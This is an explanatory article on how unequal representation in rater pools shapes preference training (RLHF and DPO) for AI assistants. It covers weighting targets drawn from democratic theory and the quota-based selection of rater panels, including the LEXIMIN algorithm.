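# Weighting unequal groups when human preferences are used to train AI

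## How groups come to count unequally in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it wide knowledge but no consistent way of answering requests. The developer then pays people, called raters, to compare the model's answers and choose between them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Most well-known chat assistants have gone through some form of this training, which strongly influences their tone, what they decline to do and how they handle contested subjects.

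Raters are rarely a cross-section of the public. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) describe rater pools (everyone whose feedback is available for training) as typically convenience samples. As a result, some groups supply more of the feedback than their share of the target population (the people whose views the developer wants the system to reflect), and others supply less.

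### From a rater's choice to a trained system

The basic unit of data is the preference comparison, one rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers had workers hold written conversations with a model on any subject they liked. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. For a separate dataset on harm, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. OpenAI supervised raters more closely in an earlier project on summarising text, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave raters detailed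 instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the raters agreed with them.

No team of raters can judge every answer a system might give. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. This requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers, then

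P(X preferred to Y) = exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives X about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss on a comparison is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher and close to zero when it scores the chosen answer much higher. The loss does not include the rater's identity.

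The next step is to train the policy, which is the system itself seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this training as maximising the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of an answer is exactly proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. When β is small, an answer that scores only modestly higher than the others gets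 most of the probability.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads that last relation backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores can equally be written in terms of the policy: r equals β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the comparisons and nothing else:

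−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model. The developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes the method much simpler to implement and the training more stable. It changes little about how much each group counts, because the method uses the same comparisons from the same raters and makes the same assumption about how people choose.

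A constitution, meaning a written list of principles for training a model, can replace part of the raters' work. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. They had the model criticise each reply against a randomly chosen principle, rewrite it, and repeat the process, then trained a model on the final versions. In a second stage, the new model produced pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices were combined with human comparisons on helpfulness to train the reward model, and reinforcement learning followed as before. Raters still judged what was helpful, but influence over what counted as harmful passed from them to whoever wrote the principles. Bai and colleagues wrote roughly ten principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative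 way" and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. Other projects have since involved members of the public in the drafting.

### Three sources of unequal weight

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that builds an assistant to guide high school students through college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students in the United States. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to students from poorer families, who depend on such advice to learn how they could afford college.

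The customers answered honestly and carefully, but income shaped their choices, and the reward model had no data on income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context. A rater's identity is hidden context whenever a developer pools comparisons anonymously.

A simple example with numbers makes it easier to see where the weight comes from. Take a pool of 1,000 raters, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, recruited from a target population that is 70% A and 30% B. On one contested question, 80% of A and 10% of B prefer answer X to answer Y. If every rater makes one comparison, the share for X is

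0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%

A reward model fitted to these choices will score X about one point above Y. It would produce the same gap for a pool with no groups in which 27% of people disliked X, so the score doesn't show that nine in ten members of B reject X.

**Who is in the pool.** B makes up 30% of the population but 10% of the raters, a third of its proportional share. This matters only on questions where the groups differ. If 80% of B also preferred X, the result would be 80% whatever the mix. Demographic groups do seem to agree on some judgements. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which 550 raters chose between possible actions in test situations, in order to evaluate models. The raters' readiness to pick actions that showed a given trait was consistent across all the demographic groups recorded, though the researchers recommend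 including a wider range of cultures and regions in future work.

**How much feedback each person gives.** Standard training gives every comparison equal weight, regardless of how many people made them. If each member of A completes twice as many comparisons as each member of B, B's share of the data falls from 10% to about 5% and support for X rises to 76%, even though the raters and their opinions are the same. The imbalance in real projects can be much greater. In Anthropic's 2022 work, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, and the researchers weighted every comparison equally. A developer can remove the effect by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater made, as Sana and colleagues do.

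**The rule that combines the feedback.** Even with a fixed pool of raters and equal effort, the result depends on how the feedback is combined. The usual method fits a single shared score to all the comparisons, counting each one equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when raters differ, this method ranks answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would. A rule that gave the two groups equal say would instead put X at (80% + 10%) / 2 = 45%, and Y would win on the same 1,000 choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight than a simple average gives them.

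### Who the raters have been

That paper by Ouyang and colleagues describes InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, and remains one of the fuller accounts of a commercial rater pool. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with them, and to save money it had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. The largest ethnic group among them was Southeast Asian, with ten people (52.6%), followed by white, with six (31.6%). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces these percentages in its discussion of whose values the method serves.

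Raters were filtered by their judgments as well as their demographics. Candidates for the InstructGPT team had to show that they judged answers much as the researchers did, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Such screening removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful people who hold different views, leaving a pool that looks more unanimous than the public it came from. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model was aligned to the preferences of its raters and of the researchers who instructed them, and that the contractors were clearly not representative of the people the models would affect.

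*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the published figures for several early pools with those for its own, PRISM. The percentages below are of people who answered demographic questions.

| Pool | Respondents | Country of residence | White | No university degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarisation (2020) | 21 | 60% US | 43% | 14% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% US | 32% | 11% |
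| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | 28 | 100% US | 68% | 18% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 26% US, 23% UK | 65% | 41% |

The early pools were all small and highly educated, but they differed so much in other ways that no single correction would suit them all. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google dialogue model, also reports that its raters may not fully reflect the user base and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

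PRISM was an attempt to do better, and much later research relies on it because it links each judgement to a profile of the person who made it. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey on their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Most then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers recruited samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere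 they ran 33 separate national studies so that a few countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate.

The PRISM dataset still leans towards young, white and educated people. Half of the participants were under 35, and nearly half lived in the US or the UK. Only 60 were born in Asia, and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East were born in Israel. These counts are a reason for caution in treating a region in PRISM as a culture.

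Kirk and colleagues also used the data to test whether the choice of raters affects others. They repeatedly drew small groups from the US sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Drawing 100 white participants appeared to serve the population better, on average, than drawing 100 representative ones, but non-white participants were worse off. The population average can therefore improve while a minority loses, the same pattern as in the Pell Grant case but here in real ratings.

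Meta followed with a larger dataset, Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with two-thirds of the comparisons in languages other than English. Subsets totalling 2,215 raters are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The median rater supplied 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues also identify a problem that recruiting more raters cannot solve. Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and the models that write those answers tend to write alike. When the researchers sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 models, 60–80% of the sets had no answer expressing traditional values, or values centred on economic and physical security. A rater who holds such values cannot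 express them by choosing among those answers. Asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values produced much more varied sets, and Community Alignment uses that approach.

Developers can also alter a pool after collection by discarding unreliable raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Raters are mostly paid workers inside managed production systems, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes the still untested hypothesis that shared working conditions push many raters' judgements in the same direction.

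Far less is publicly known about the raters behind recent commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their leading models. On the twelve indicators for how companies acquire training data, the average was 31%. Google and Meta scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none of the indicators. One of the twelve covers the pay, location and labour protections of the people who produce data. None covers their age, ethnicity, religion or politics, so a company could earn full marks without disclosing these details about the people whose judgements its model learned from. Sana and colleagues noted in February 2026 that public datasets still rarely include demographic detail of the kind PRISM offers.

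## Choosing whose views the system should reflect, and in what shares

A group is over- or under-represented only relative to a target. In the pool of 1,000 raters, B's 10% share is too small for a population that is 30% B, about right for a product whose users are 90% A, and irrelevant if the raters are only meant to apply the company's rules. The mathematics of preference training assumes a target. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats raters' choices as samples of one quantity, the chance that a person drawn at random from the target population prefers one answer to another. This definition works for any population, so the developer has to choose one.

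On a contested question, the choice of target can decide the outcome. If B carries a share b of the total weight, support for X is

0.8 × (1 − b) + 0.1 × b = 0.8 − 0.7b

| Basis for the shares | Weight of B | Support for X | Score of X minus score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 10% | 73% | 1.0 | X |
| Population | 30% | 59% | 0.4 | X |
| Two equal groups | 50% | 45% | −0.2 | Y |

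The two answers tie when b is 3/7, or about 43%. Correcting the pool to match the census cuts X's lead in score by more than half, but B still loses. The result reverses only if the target gives B well over its share of the population, and a developer would need to justify that choice.

### Counting every person or every user equally

Democratic theory usually starts from equal weight for each member of a population. Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that an authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, and that fairness in politics requires an equal distribution of power. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has a matching condition called anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice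 Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that anonymity rules out any weighted voting. They leave open whether it should apply to AI training, where some raters have more experience than others and some take their opinions from other raters. Giving people equal weight can also require giving raters unequal weight. In the example, each B rater represents more people than each A rater does, and so has to count for more.

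The main objection to representing groups in proportion to their size is that some groups can lose repeatedly. Steve Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that people often think a majority verdict gives even the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they vote on many issues and have other chances to win. A group that disagrees with the majority on most contested questions has few such chances, even if the annotator pool accurately reflects its size.

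Giving each person equal weight also requires deciding who belongs to the population. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect, and add that others may have to speak for small children and animals. In practice the population is usually defined much more narrowly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), observe that most elections give equal weight to members of a restricted electorate and none to anyone else. A developer who matches raters to the US census likewise gives no weight to users in other countries.

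Giving each user equal weight avoids some of this difficulty, because a company can count its users and they are the people who read the answers. The LaMDA researchers at Google used this standard when they warned that their raters might not reflect the user base. If B made up 15% of users, support for X would be 69.5%, close to the figure for the raw pool. But a user base partly reflects earlier decisions about the product. If members of B find the assistant unhelpful and leave, the group's views will count for less in the next round of training, which may make the assistant suit the remaining members even less. In the Pell Grant example, the college-admissions company gave its customers equal weight, and students from poorer families still lost out.

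This target also leaves out people who don't use the product. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts as stakeholders everyone a system affects directly or indirectly, including whole communities and the broader public. For example, when an employer uses a language model to screen application letters, the applicants have an interest in how the model judges people, even though they are not its users.

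### Equal weight for each group

Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majority rule conflicts with political equality because it does not account for the power that comes from numbers. Each member of a persistent minority has one vote, like everyone else, but has fewer people to form a majority with. This argument supports giving such a minority more than its proportional share, though it does not by itself show that groups should have equal shares.

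If two groups of different sizes get equal shares, each member of the smaller group counts more than each member of the larger one. In a population that is 70% A and 30% B, each member of B would count about 2.3 times as much as each member of A. If B were 1% of the population, each member would count 99 times as much.

The result also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose a researcher divides A into two groups, older and younger, and 80% of each prefers X. With three groups, average support for X is (80% + 80% + 10%) / 3, or about 57%. X wins again, although nobody has changed their mind. Under this target, whoever defines the groups can decide close questions, and anyone who wants X has a motive to argue that A is really two communities.

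### More weight for people with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power in any decision should be proportional to what they stand to gain or lose from it. They accept equal votes in general elections because they think citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. Where stakes are plainly unequal, they argue, equal votes fail to show equal respect, because people with little to lose can override those with a great deal to lose. The Pell Grant case fits this description. In the running example, if weights start from population figures and each member of B has more than 1.75 times as much at stake as each member of A, B's share of the weight passes 43% and Y wins.

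They also prove that if everyone votes for the option that serves them better, weighting votes by how much is at stake for each person prevents the cycles that equal votes can produce, where majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The weight of a vote is the difference that the choice makes to the voter's interests, after an adjustment that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. X therefore beats Y exactly when the total adjusted gain of those who do better under X exceeds the total adjusted loss of the others, which means that X has the higher total of adjusted interests. Since these totals place all the options in one order, the majorities can't form a cycle.

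Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who could measure stakes this well would still need a vote, because knowing how much a decision matters to a person doesn't reveal which option the person favours. In many cases an organiser knows roughly who has most to lose without knowing what they want.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar view on grounds of personal autonomy. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each person favours a different proposal, which matters enormously to them, and opposes the other two, which matter very little to them. If votes are equal, all three proposals fail and everyone loses on the matter they care about most, but if votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass. To the worry that rich people would gain more votes because they own more, Angell and Huseby reply that the amount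 of money at stake is a poor measure of the strength of an interest. A small community about to lose a site central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment in the land. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

The principle would be difficult to apply to training data because Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result requires a separate set of weights for every pair of options. A rater who judges 67 pairs of answers, the median in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, would need 67 weights. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which also defends weighting by stakes, adds that stakes can be uncertain, impossible to compare on one scale, changed by the decision itself, or exaggerated by people who want more influence. It recommends declaring stakes openly as assumptions and suggests that using separate classes of affected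 people may be more honest than using a single number. A developer could follow that advice by setting rough weights for a few sensitive subjects, such as financial aid or disability, and using population shares for the rest.

### Diversity without fixed shares

A developer can also aim to include a wide range of people without matching their numbers to anything. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge made the classic argument for this, about legislatures, in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). She distinguished deliberation, in which people exchange reasons, from aggregation, in which they count votes, and argued that having representatives who share the background of the people they speak for matters far more in deliberation. Such representatives communicate better with a group that distrusts outsiders, and they know from experience about interests that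 nobody has yet put into words.

Diversity does not require proportional numbers. Someone has to be present to make a point, but a second person making the same point may add little. In the example, the 100 raters from B may be enough to explain what is wrong with X.

Preference comparisons, however, record people's choices without their reasons. Training a reward model on a diverse pool still gives each group some share of the weight, and the makeup of the raw pool determines those shares unless someone sets them. X scores about one point above Y whether or not the members of B could have explained their objection. Diversity is therefore more useful in tasks where participants can say or write something, such as drafting principles or searching for harms, than in pooling choices between answers.

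### What the raters are there to do

These targets have no agreed ranking. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) includes among its open questions how to identify stakeholders and how to assess their relative importance. Coyne makes the choice more manageable by asking what a developer wants raters' judgements for, and distinguishes three roles.

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they have no reason to defer to the rater. Under the evidence model, raters supply information that the designers lack, either about a fact or about what a community thinks, and ignoring it would be irrational. Under the authority model, raters have standing to settle the question. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason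 to act even if the developer disagrees.

Four of Coyne's examples show how the role affects recruitment.

| Question | Role of the raters | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would |
| Is its advice about a medicine's dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | A sample that reflects the community |
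| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A random, representative group |

If raters only extend the designers' judgement, the relevant figure is how often they agree with the designers, and B's share of the pool does not matter in itself. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because of how OpenAI screened its raters. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 project, which gave workers more freedom, under the evidence model.

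When preferences are used as evidence about facts, the raters should be knowledgeable, and sometimes diverse. If X and Y gave different doses of a drug and the members of B were pharmacists, the fact that nine in ten of them reject X would be a strong reason to prefer Y, whatever their share of the population. Brighouse and Fleurbaey oppose giving experts extra votes in politics, arguing that expertise confers no right to represent other people's interests, but they allow that giving the better informed more weight may be acceptable when everyone wants the same thing. Judgments about harm are less clear-cut. Coyne draws on the philosophical view that people in a particular social position are often the only ones who can foresee how a decision will hurt them, which favours a wide range of raters over a proportional sample.

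A developer who collects preferences to learn a community's views should weight each group by its share of the population and keep the percentages instead of recording only what the majority prefers. If 59% of the community prefer X, reporting just a majority for X discards the figure the developer set out to learn.

The choice between weighting groups by population, equally or by their stakes matters most under the authority model, because the raters' claim to authority rests on fairness. Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative selection and the developer has agreed to be bound by them, an agreement that is seldom explicit. He adds that a minority may deserve extra weight but doesn't say how much.

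A developer that mixes the roles can undermine its own target. Screening out people who disagree with the designers makes sense under extension, but the remaining raters can't then be said to speak for the public. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its raters as independent while controlling their judgements, and so appear to hand off responsibility it still holds. He proposes splitting the work into separate questions, each with its own raters and method. This costs more, and someone must still decide how much each question counts when the answers conflict.

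### Demographic groups, opinion groups and individuals

Most of these targets require a developer to sort people into groups. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish forming groups before collecting feedback, for example by country, from forming them afterwards. They also mention giving each group its own system, so that no group has to accept another's preferences. However, this would divide people further and would not work for a government that needs one system for all its citizens.

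Demographic categories are practical because censuses publish the size of many groups, so a developer can see who is missing. Their weakness is that members of a group disagree. In the example, 270 of the 1,000 raters prefer Y, including 180 members of A. Raising the weight of B increases the influence of the 10 members of B who prefer X and reduces that of the 180 members of A who prefer Y.

Grouping participants by how they voted would put those 270 people in the same opinion group. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) defend a related idea from political theory in *Discursive Representation*. They argue that a democracy can represent discourses as well as persons or groups, and that this is especially useful in international settings, where no single electorate exists. The drawback of opinion groups is that no census records their size. If the pool is a developer's only evidence of how common a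 view is, the developer can't tell from it that the view is under-represented.

A developer can also model each person separately instead of using groups. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate an individual's preferences from a handful of choices by assuming that everyone's preferences are different mixtures of a few common components. These methods let a system adapt to each user, but this may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. The methods also do not determine what the system should do when it must give everyone the same answer.

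### How much a demographic label reveals

Two studies seem to disagree about whether demographic groups are worth tracking. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing a rater's demographics helps to predict that rater's judgements. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. The study used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 American raters, about 22 each on average, of whether online comments were toxic.

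The researchers compared three models. The baseline learned each rater's habits from that rater's past judgements. The second added a component shared by everyone in the same demographic group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The third had the same component but assigned raters to groups at random, to test whether any improvement came from the demographic information or from the larger model. Predictions were scored on a scale up to 100 that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments. For women, the baseline scored 62.2, the model with real gender groups 62.3 and the model with random groups 62.4. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference between models was statistically significant for any of the four attributes.

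In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a system trained on one group's feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

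The researchers then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, repeated this with seven starting models, and had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 (about five percentage points) higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' feedback was 0.046. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant.

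Both findings can be true, because one concerns individuals and the other concerns averages. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another find a certain answer toxic. Guessing a person's view from their group would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Over thousands of ratings, though, individual differences largely cancel out and the ten-point gap remains, so a model trained on one group learns something different from a model trained on the other. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity among raters in the same group was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

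The 2023 experiment was also a hard test of whether demographics help, because its baseline already had each rater's earlier judgements, which may reflect whatever influence gender or age had on them. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can help as a first estimate when a developer knows nothing else about a person. They tested a broad notion of toxicity, and expect group labels to help more with content about the groups themselves.

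Ali and colleagues measured modest effects, even though they compared models trained entirely on one group with models trained entirely on the other. Raising B from 10% to 30% of the weight is a fifth of that change, so if effects grow in proportion, it would move such a score by about one percentage point. How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority verdict. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so a higher score for emotional awareness means higher by that model's standard, which may be closer to some groups' views than to others'.

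Demographics are more useful to a developer for setting the mix of a rater pool than for guessing what a particular rater thinks. If a group is missing from the pool, a general profile of that group is a poor substitute for asking its members.

### Overlapping groups and privacy

People belong to several groups at once, and the effect of belonging to one can depend on the others. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example that being a man means something different depending on a person's education. They tested one attribute at a time, and suggest that groups defined this way may have been too coarse to improve predictions.

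Dividing raters into finer groups soon leaves too few people in each. That study had five categories for gender, seven for age, five for sexual orientation and ten for education, counting "other" and "prefer not to say". These allow 1,750 combinations, with fewer than three raters each on average, even though the dataset is far larger than most rater pools. Some single categories were also tiny, with only 23 non-binary raters and 25 who had not finished high school. If every combination had equal weight, one or two people would represent thousands, so a developer has to choose which overlaps matter and leave the others uncorrected.

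Small groups also make raters easier to identify. A combination of age, education, gender and sexual orientation may match only one person in the pool, and it is stored with that person's opinions on sensitive subjects. Orlikowski and colleagues used only attributes that raters had reported themselves. They suggest that when demographic details do not improve a model, collecting them may violate privacy for no benefit. Modelling each rater individually does not remove the problem, because a model of one person's preferences is also personal information.

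Some people decline to say which group they belong to. In the 2023 data, between 7% and 13% of raters were recorded as "prefer not to say", depending on the attribute, though this included some who had given conflicting answers. A developer cannot place these people in a group, so if members of B are more reluctant than members of A to disclose their group, the recorded share of B will be too low.

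A developer that doesn't record which group each rater belongs to cannot find out that group B makes up 10% of the raters but 30% of the population. A developer that does collect this information can limit the intrusion by asking only about attributes for which it has set a target, and by storing each rater's final weight instead of their answers. With only two groups, though, the weight reveals which group a rater belongs to.

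## Recruiting and selecting raters by quota

A developer who has chosen a target population can try to match it before training begins by controlling who becomes a rater. The usual tool is a quota, which sets a lower and an upper limit on how many raters come from a category. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

Researchers can apply quotas during recruitment, closing each category once it is full. Kirk and colleagues used ready-made samples of this kind for the British and American parts of PRISM. The recruitment platform offered them only for those two countries and required at least 300 people to guarantee that a sample was representative. The finished samples were still somewhat skewed compared with recent census figures.

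The alternative is to recruit a large pool first and then select a panel from it. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to advise on policy, work this way. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers invite thousands of people at random, of whom typically 2–5% respond, and an algorithm then selects the panel by lottery (sortition). The volunteers include too many people from some groups, such as college graduates, much as rater pools do.

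### Setting the limits

To set quotas, an organiser needs a panel size k, each group's share p of the target population, and a tolerance τ. Each group must then have between p(1 − τ)k and p(1 + τ)k seats. In the example with a pool of 900 raters from A and 100 from B, the target is 70% A and 30% B. For a panel of 200 and a tolerance of 10%, B must have between 54 and 66 seats and A between 126 and 154.

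The scarcest group limits the size of the panel. A panel of 400 would need at least 108 members of B, but the pool has only 100. The largest panel that satisfies these quotas has 370 members, so at least 630 of the 1,000 raters must be left out.

Quotas on several attributes at once are harder to satisfy. In their 2026 study of preference training, Sana and colleagues set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Most target shares came from Census Bureau estimates, and those for religion came from a Pew Research Center survey. With a tolerance of 10%, the largest panel they could form from 1,394 PRISM raters had 145 members. They set no limits on the answers "other" and "prefer not to say", so people who gave those answers had no guaranteed share of the panel. These categories were sparse or ambiguous, and limits on them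 could have made the quotas impossible to meet.

### What single-attribute quotas leave open

Suppose a panel of 100 must be half women and half under 40. It could have 25 people from each combination of gender and age, but it could also meet both quotas with 50 younger women and 50 older men, leaving out younger men and older women entirely.

Setting a quota for every combination of attributes is rarely practical. Seven attributes with only three categories each would give 2,187 combinations, far more than the 145 seats on Sana and colleagues' panel.

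Flanigan and colleagues examined how well a national panel in the United Kingdom, with 110 seats and 1,727 volunteers, represented combinations of attributes. They compared the expected share of each pair of attributes on the panel with its share in a population survey. Most pairs were close, but a few were off by more than 15 percentage points. The panel shares were much closer to the product of the two attributes' quotas, as if the attributes were unrelated.

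Setting a separate quota for each attribute can hurt a group whose members tend to share a second attribute. Suppose group B is 30% of the target population, and 80% of B has no degree, compared with half of the population overall. Members of B without a degree then make up 24% of the population, but multiplying the two quotas gives 30% × 50% = 15%. A panel of 200 with that share would meet both quotas but give them about 30 seats instead of 48.

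Organisers sometimes add quotas for a few combinations of attributes that matter to them. Flanigan and colleagues also suggest accounting for combinations in the lottery, with a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between a combination's expected share of the panel and its share of the population. Both remedies require population figures for the combinations, which are harder to find than figures for single attributes.

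Demographic quotas may also do little to make a panel's opinions match those of the pool it is drawn from. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports a test with panels of 40 selected from a pool of 1,151 people. Without quotas, an average of 9.4% of panel members would have needed a different level of concern about climate change for the panel's spread of concern to match the pool's. The figure was 9.5% with seven demographic quotas and 3.5% with quotas on climate concern itself. Everyone in this pool had the same chance of selection even with the quotas, so there was little demographic skew to correct. Demographic quotas could have a larger effect in a more lopsided pool.

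Quotas also cannot undo self-selection within a category. If a developer sets a quota for people without a degree, the people who fill it are those who signed up to rate AI answers, and they may think differently from people without a degree who would never sign up.

### Drawing a panel with LEXIMIN

Many panels usually satisfy the same quotas, and the method of choosing among them determines each person's chance of being selected, called their inclusion probability. Older algorithms added one person at a time, drawing from whichever category seemed most urgent to fill. This could leave people with an unusual combination of attributes almost no chance of being selected.

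Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a panel of 200 that needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. The pool contains 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Drawing 100 men and 100 women at random would satisfy the quotas and give everyone a 10% chance. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits such panels, previously used an algorithm that draws each member from the category whose quota is most urgent to fill. Here it would alternate between liberals and men for the first 198 draws. The conservative woman is neither, so her overall chance of selection would be at most 0.2%.

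LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed, assigns a probability to each panel that satisfies the quotas. A person's inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them. LEXIMIN first makes the lowest inclusion probability as high as possible. It then fixes the inclusion probabilities that cannot rise any further, raises the lowest of the rest, and repeats this until everyone's is fixed. It draws a panel after this process is complete.

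An example from the same paper has five volunteers and three seats. The panel must have exactly two young people and one older person, with at least one man and one woman.

| Volunteer | Attributes | Inclusion probability, older algorithm | Inclusion probability, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Young woman | 58% | 67% |
| Bob | Older man | 67% | 50% |
| Ciara | Young woman | 58% | 67% |
| Dan | Young man | 83% | 67% |
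| Ella | Older woman | 33% | 50% |

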